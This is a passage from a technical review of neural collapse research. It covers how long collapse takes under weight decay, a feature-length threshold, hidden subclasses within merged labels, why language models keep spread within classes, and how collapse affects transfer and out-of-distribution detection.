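The case for flatness comes from the opposite intervention. When Han, Adilova and colleagues rewarded sharp solutions on CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed around 60%, compared with about 78% at best, and recovered after they replaced the reward with standard regularization. They also prove that exact collapse leads to flatness as the last layer's weights grow, which may be why the two often appear together. But neither collapse nor flatness guarantees good accuracy on new data, since networks can also collapse on random labels. Han, Adilova and colleagues accept this and add the condition that the training features represent the whole population.

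### How many steps collapse takes

A rough estimate is possible if the within-class variance shrinks as e^(−2λt), the rate that the free-feature model of Tirer and colleagues guarantees for a feature penalty of strength λ. With λ = 5×10⁻⁴, a hundredfold reduction takes

t = ln(100)/(2λ) = 4.605/0.001 ≈ 4,600

units of time, and brings features ten times closer to their class mean. Each step of gradient descent advances time by the step size, so this is about 46,000 steps at a step size of 0.1. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images, that comes to roughly 118 epochs. At a step size of 0.01 it would be ten times as many.

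Real training can differ from this estimate by a large factor. Weight decay acts on the weights, not directly on the features, and a momentum coefficient of 0.9 makes each step count about ten times as much. The estimate also uses the model's slowest rate, because spread shrinks faster in directions the last layer uses.

By this estimate, a learning-rate schedule can keep the metrics above zero. Zhao and colleagues divided the step size by ten after one third of training and again after two thirds, so about 90% of the total time t falls in the first third and less than 1% in the last. For 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with an initial step size of 0.1, no momentum and the same λ, the formula gives 7.4% of the variance remaining after the first third and 5.5% at the end. If the step size kept falling by a constant factor at regular intervals, the total time would stay finite however many steps followed,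 and the variance given by the formula would never reach zero.

In experiments by Jacot and colleagues, the imbalance between linear layers fell exponentially, then leveled off because the step size was too large. Cutting the step size tenfold made the imbalance fall again, but more slowly. A smaller step size can therefore allow tighter classes, but training takes longer to reach them.

Zhao and colleagues tested longer training by extending selected runs of their 9-layer ResNet on Fashion-MNIST from 200 epochs to as many as 2,000. With SGD, the collapse metrics generally fell further in every run, so the shorter runs had stopped partway. After the extra epochs, stronger decay still generally went with more collapse.

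In a separate comparison of Adam and AdamW over 2,000 epochs, longer training improved AdamW's NC1 and NC2 metrics for some decay strengths but barely changed NC3.

### A feature length that marks collapse

Rupa proposed the average length of the features as a simple indicator of when collapse happens. The threshold, fn*, is this average at the first epoch when the trace ratio falls below the chosen cut-off. For a given type of network and dataset, fn* varied little between runs, with a standard deviation below 8% of its mean.

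The table shows how the threshold and the time of collapse changed on MNIST. Unless a row lists a different setting, the network had five hidden layers, ReLU units and a weight decay of 10⁻⁴. Epoch counts include the first 200 epochs, which used cross-entropy.

| Network | Trace-ratio cut-off | Epoch of collapse | fn* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.05 | 273 | 1.43 |
| Three hidden layers | 0.05 | 250 | 1.42 |
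| Five hidden layers | 0.01 | 297 | 1.08 |
| Seven hidden layers | 0.01 | 340 | 1.11 |
| Tanh units | 0.05 | 220 | 1.33 |
| GELU units | 0.05 | 260 | 2.12 |
| Decay 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 380 | 1.04 |
| Decay 5×10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 290 | 0.98 |
| Decay 5×10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | not reached | none |

Rupa concludes that three hidden layers collapse fastest and that depth hardly affects fn*. The different cut-offs make the first claim doubtful, since the shallow networks had an easier target. The cut-offs also affect the comparison of activation functions. At the looser cut-off of 0.05, the ReLU network's threshold was 1.81 instead of 1.08, much closer to GELU's.

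In Rupa's plain networks, the trace ratio stalled at about 0.03 with a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴. Zhao and colleagues found tightly clustered classes under Adam at a decay a hundred times as strong, so a decay that is too strong for one network may not be too strong for another. Rupa's networks had no batch normalization, which may have made them more sensitive to decay.

The threshold is close to 1 in the plain ReLU networks because squared error trains the correct class's score toward 1. If a feature and its class's weight vector have the same length and direction, each needs a length of about 1 to produce that score. Rupa's calculation with free features gives 0.95 for ten classes, and this value hardly depends on weight decay when the decay is weak. The calculation does not explain why a 20-layer ResNet had a threshold of 5.87 on MNIST. That network collapsed at epoch 110, during what the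 paper describes as the cross-entropy phase, so the different loss may be part of the reason.

Feature length was a poor predictor of when collapse begins. In all 12 runs that Rupa checked, it dropped below its threshold before the trace ratio reached 0.01. The lead averaged 75 epochs but varied widely. The threshold is also known only from runs that have already collapsed. Training loss, training error and the sizes of weights and gradients gave about as much warning.

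An intervention also gave evidence against feature length as the cause. Before the switch to squared error, Rupa multiplied the last hidden layer's weights by 0.3 or 3, which changed the average feature length from 16 to about 5 or 49. In both cases the average length later settled near 1.1, and the time of collapse did not change significantly.

### Early stopping and augmentation on ImageNet

*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* attributes the wide spread of features within ImageNet classes partly to early stopping and strong data augmentation. With augmentation, full collapse would require the network to give every altered version of a photograph the same feature. This is harder than doing so for a fixed set of photographs, and a crop may leave out the labeled object.

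Both explanations are plausible, but the paper does not test either one by changing that factor alone and measuring the spread. It does compare standard augmentation with two stronger kinds in a pretrained 50-layer ResNet. Accuracy rose from 75.2% with standard augmentation to 75.8% with RandAugment and 76.2% with AutoAugment, but the paper does not give the spread for these runs.

The paper's MNIST network collapsed almost completely under the ImageNet recipe, which suggests that the difficulty of the task, more than the recipe, limits collapse on ImageNet. But the recipe could still prevent collapse on ImageNet, because a network fits MNIST very quickly and the same number of epochs then leaves far more time for the features in each class to draw together.

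## What the remaining spread contains: hidden subclasses and language models

The spread that remains within a class after training could be noise, meaning accidental differences between training examples. It could also be information about the inputs that the labels leave out.

The collapse metrics measure only how large the spread is, so they cannot distinguish hidden subclasses from noise. Suppose two classes have means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each consists of two equally common subclasses. One subclass is centered 0.01 above the class mean and the other 0.01 below it, with noise of standard deviation 0.001 in each coordinate. The trace ratio is then about 0.0001, a hundredth of Rupa's cut-off for collapse. But the two subclasses are 20 standard deviations apart, so the second coordinate identifies the subclass almost perfectly.

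### Original classes inside merged ones

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for such hidden structure by withholding known labels from a network. (This is a different Yang from the one who measured distances between images.) They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on the merged labels. Its NC1 metric fell and its five class means approached a simplex frame, as in ordinary training.

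Under exact collapse, no classifier using these features could have identified more than half of the images correctly by their original class.

To recover the original classes, Yang and colleagues applied t-SNE, which maps feature vectors to points in a plane and is designed to keep close neighbors together. They then used a clustering algorithm to split each merged class into two groups, and trained a new linear layer on the network's features with the ten groups as labels. This layer classified more than 93% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, about as many as the same kind of network trained on all ten true labels.

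The procedure used the number of original classes, but it used the original labels only at the end, to match each group with a class name. The clustering used only training images, so the features that had apparently collapsed still contained information about the original classes.

The original classes became visible early in training, before the merged labels pulled each pair together. Features from the same original class were still closer to each other than to features from the other class in the pair, even after the training error reached zero and after 1,000 epochs. Longer training might eventually remove the difference.

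The reverse experiment gave a similar result. When Yang and colleagues split every CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels, the features first formed 10 clusters rather than 20. At the end of training, the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than to other classes.

How much of this structure remains depends on how different the subclasses are. CIFAR-100's classes are officially grouped into 20 sets of five similar classes. In a network trained on these 20 labels, the features of bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but were separate from those of buses, pickup trucks and trains. The features of crabs and lobsters also overlapped. When the classes were grouped at random instead, their features were much better separated. Subclasses may also partly explain why features spread more in hard ImageNet classes such as "velvet", which includes several kinds of object.

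A DenseNet kept this structure, but in a VGG network the two original classes in each pair were indistinguishable even early in training, and Yang and colleagues could not explain why. They also prove that a network with one hidden layer can separate clusters that share a label. The proof covers only an early stage of training from small initial weights, so it does not show that the separation lasts through the terminal phase.

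Some of the remaining spread is probably noise. In Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's MNIST experiment, the correlations between hidden units in one random half of a class became less similar to those in the other half, which stable subclasses would not explain.

### Why a language model needs spread

A language model needs some of the spread within its classes, whereas an image classifier does not need to distinguish airplanes from dogs if they have the same label. The language model computes a feature from a context (the text so far), and its last layer turns this feature into a score for each possible next token. The class of a context is the token that actually follows it, so exact collapse would require all contexts that precede the same token to have the same feature.

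Suppose only two tokens are possible. The first has probability 0.9 after one context and 0.6 after another, so it is the more likely token both times. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts these probabilities. For the model to give the first token probability p, the gap between the two tokens' scores (logits) must be log(p/(1−p)), which is 2.20 for the first context and 0.41 for the second. The last layer computes this gap as ⟨w_1 − w_2, h⟩ plus a constant, so the two contexts must have different features. If w_1 − w_2 has length 2, the features must be at least 1.79/2, or about 0.90, apart.

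If the two contexts had the same feature, the model would have to predict the same probability for both. If the contexts are equally common, the best choice is 0.75, which raises the average loss from 0.499 to 0.562 nats. This increase of 0.063 nats is the mutual information between the context and the next token, which is the average amount that knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the token.

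Even identical contexts can have different continuations. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) gives an example from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. More than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three-quarters of those. The phrase's feature therefore belongs to more than one class and cannot lie at the mean of each.

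### Collapse as a goal for language models

Wu and Papyan tested whether language models move toward collapse as they grow. They trained transformers with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, treating each of its 29,233 different tokens as a class. The models had at most 1,024 features, too few for a simplex frame with one point per class.

Wu and Papyan found that their measure of spread fell as language models became wider and trained for longer, and that stronger weight decay lowered it further. Models with less spread also predicted new text better. These results suggested that the remaining spread was a shortcoming that larger models and more training would reduce, although Wu and Papyan thought full collapse highly improbable for language.

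Part of the fall they report may come from longer features, because of how they measured spread. They took the pairwise measure that Galanti and colleagues use and divided it again by the squared distance between the two class means. Doubling the length of every feature therefore divides their measure by four, even though the relative spread stays the same. The class means in their models did move farther from the center as width and training increased.

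*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that a measure with the same extra division produced a false trend in an earlier version of the paper. It made the spread appear to differ by two orders of magnitude between models of different sizes. Without the extra division, the spread showed no consistent trend with size.

Wu and Papyan also tested whether collapse and performance are related when model size is fixed. They trained 21 copies of one small model, changing only the order of the training data. The spread accounted for 19% of the variation in loss on new text, with a p-value of 0.0485. This is weak evidence, because they tested seven measures of collapse and one p-value this low could easily arise by chance. The agreement between the last layer and the nearest-class-mean rule accounted for 49% of the variation, which is much more convincing.

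*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) assigns each context a probability for every possible next token, instead of treating a single token as correct. It concludes that gathering all contexts with the same next token at one point does not minimize the training loss, and the two-context example shows why.

### How much of the variance is context

Abrahao measured the spread in 14 published models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The measurements use Wikipedia text and vectors from one layer before the final one. A clustering algorithm sorted the tokens into ten broad categories according to their mean vectors. The total variance then splits exactly into three parts:

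- The spread of contexts that precede the same token made up 79–91%.
- The differences between tokens in the same category made up about 4–13%.
- The differences between categories made up 4–12%.

GPT-2 XL was an exception, with 69% for contexts and 28% for categories. Abrahao treats it as a degenerate case because its category means lie almost along one line.

With tokens as classes, the first part is the within-class variance and the other two make up the between-class variance. For the other 13 models, this gives a trace ratio between about 4 and 11 when common tokens are weighted more heavily, as in these percentages, so these models are far from collapse. The shares were similar when Abrahao used more text and covered about 25,000 tokens instead of about 500.

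Abrahao interprets this variance as stored information and supports the interpretation with a lower bound on spread. Take a category of two tokens, a and b, and let q(h) be the probability that the model gives to a when the next token is one of the two. Let q̄ be the average of q over contexts, I the mutual information between the context and the choice of token, and R an upper limit on the length of w_a − w_b. The proof has three steps:

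- If contexts carry information about the choice, q must vary between them: its variance is at least q̄(1−q̄)I.
- A probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the gap between the scores, so the variance of the gap is at least 16 times the variance of q.
- The gap changes at most R times as fast as the feature, so the variance of the gap is at most R² times the total spread D of the features.

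Together these give

D ≥ 16 q̄(1−q̄) I / R².

In the two-context example, q̄ = 0.75, I = 0.063 and R = 2, so the spread must be at least 0.047. The features are at least 0.90 apart, so the actual spread is at least 0.20, about four times the bound.

The theorem covers only categories of two tokens. Abrahao conjectures a version for larger categories, with a weaker constant. The bound also falls as R grows, so a model with larger last-layer weights can have less spread.

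The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, because D includes the distance between the two tokens' means. If the context almost always determined the next token, the features could gather at two points, one per token, and still satisfy the bound. Collapsing each token's contexts to one point is wrong because many contexts leave the next token uncertain to different degrees, as in the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6.

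Abrahao checked the bound on 286 pairs of tokens in four models, using the variance of the score gap directly. It held for every pair, as it must, but the median variance was 21 times the minimum the bound allows. The information requirement therefore explains only a small part of this variance.

A more informative test compared whole categories. Token means were farther apart in categories where the choice of token depended more on context. This correlation was positive in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping tokens. One model's estimates of this dependence on context also predicted the distances between token means in another model, with a median rank correlation of 0.76. The result is therefore unlikely to come only from estimating both quantities with the same model.

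However, the spread of contexts within each token, which makes up 79–91% of the variance, did not follow this information. Abrahao suggests that this spread helps predict all the tokens outside the category, which is plausible, but these experiments do not test it. There is good evidence that some of the spread is information the model needs, but much weaker evidence that most of it is.

Further training does not steadily tighten the clusters in these models either. In Pythia checkpoints saved during training, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 6%. In four of the six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 while predictions kept improving. According to Abrahao, *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) found a different outcome in artificial languages, where category structure appeared early and then steadily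 dissolved.

### Transfer to new classes

Spread that a classifier does not need for its own labels may help with another task. Hui and colleagues found that networks with tighter classes were less accurate after retraining on finer distinctions. Galanti and colleagues reach a more favorable view by studying new classes drawn at random from the same source as the training classes. They prove that if a network is trained on many classes and each class's features are tightly clustered, the features of each new class should be too.

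Tight new classes are easy to learn from a few examples. For k new classes with n examples each, Galanti and colleagues bound the expected error of the nearest-class-mean rule by

16(k−1)V(1 + 1/n),

where V is their pairwise measure of spread on the new classes. With five classes, five examples of each and V = 0.001, the bound is 7.7%. Once V exceeds about 0.013, the bound is above 100% and no longer useful.

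They tested this by training networks on some classes of a dataset and then fitting a new linear layer to other classes. With a 28-layer ResNet on Mini-ImageNet, accuracy on five new classes was 72% when the layer was fitted to five images per class and 58% when it was fitted to one, compared with 20% for guessing.

Increasing the number of training classes from 5 to 60 made the features of new classes cluster more tightly and raised accuracy on those classes, but it left the training classes more spread out.

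In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) trained three networks, each with two parts before the last linear layer, on 100 ImageNet classes. They tested how well the networks transferred to entirely different datasets, including flowers, birds and aircraft, and whether the networks could detect that images from these datasets were unfamiliar.

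The first part, the encoder, had an extra loss term that pushed each feature away from its nearest neighbor. This term grows without limit as two features merge, so it rules out exact collapse. The second part, the projector, had two layers with weights fixed as simplex frames to encourage collapse.

The table compares features from the two parts, with errors averaged over eight datasets. Transfer error is the error of a new classifier trained on the features. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

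| Network | Features from | NC1 | Transfer error (%) | Detection error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | encoder | 2.18 | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| VGG17 | projector | 0.39 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet18 | encoder | 1.76 | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| ResNet18 | projector | 0.34 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| Small vision transformer | encoder | 5.77 | 52.6 | 90.9 |
| Small vision transformer | projector | 2.75 | 63.5 | 83.2 |

In all three networks, the more collapsed features were better for detection and worse for transfer. Using each part for the task it suited also gave lower errors than an ordinary VGG17, which had errors of 49.5% on transfer and 94.9% on detection. But error on the original 100 classes rose from 12.2% to 12.6%. Transfer hardly improved for the vision transformer.

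The encoder and projector also differ in depth and in how they get their weights, so the table does not isolate the effect of collapse. In other results from Harun and colleagues, a lower NC1 did not always come with better detection. A VGG17 with only one projector layer had a slightly lower NC1 than the standard version (0.375 against 0.393) but a higher detection error (87.4% against 65.1%). A wider projector lowered NC1 to 0.320 but also detected unfamiliar images less well than the standard one.

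### Detection without exact collapse

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) detects unfamiliar inputs using a weaker assumption than exact collapse. It assumes that the class means form a simplex frame and that each familiar feature's distance to its own class mean is less than half the distance between two means. Such a feature is close to one mean and far from the others, while an unfamiliar one tends to be far from all of them, so the detector combines the distance to the nearest mean with the variance of the distances to all the means. It performed best of the methods the paper compared on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

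A simplified version with ordinary distances shows how much collapse this requires. Suppose ten class means form a simplex frame with vectors of length 1. A feature at its class mean is at distance 0 from it and 1.49 from each of the other nine, so the variance of its distances is 0.20. A feature at the center is at distance 1 from every mean, so the variance is zero. Moving the first feature 0.1 away from its mean, at right angles to all the class means, lowers the variance only to about 0.17, which is still easy to distinguish from zero.
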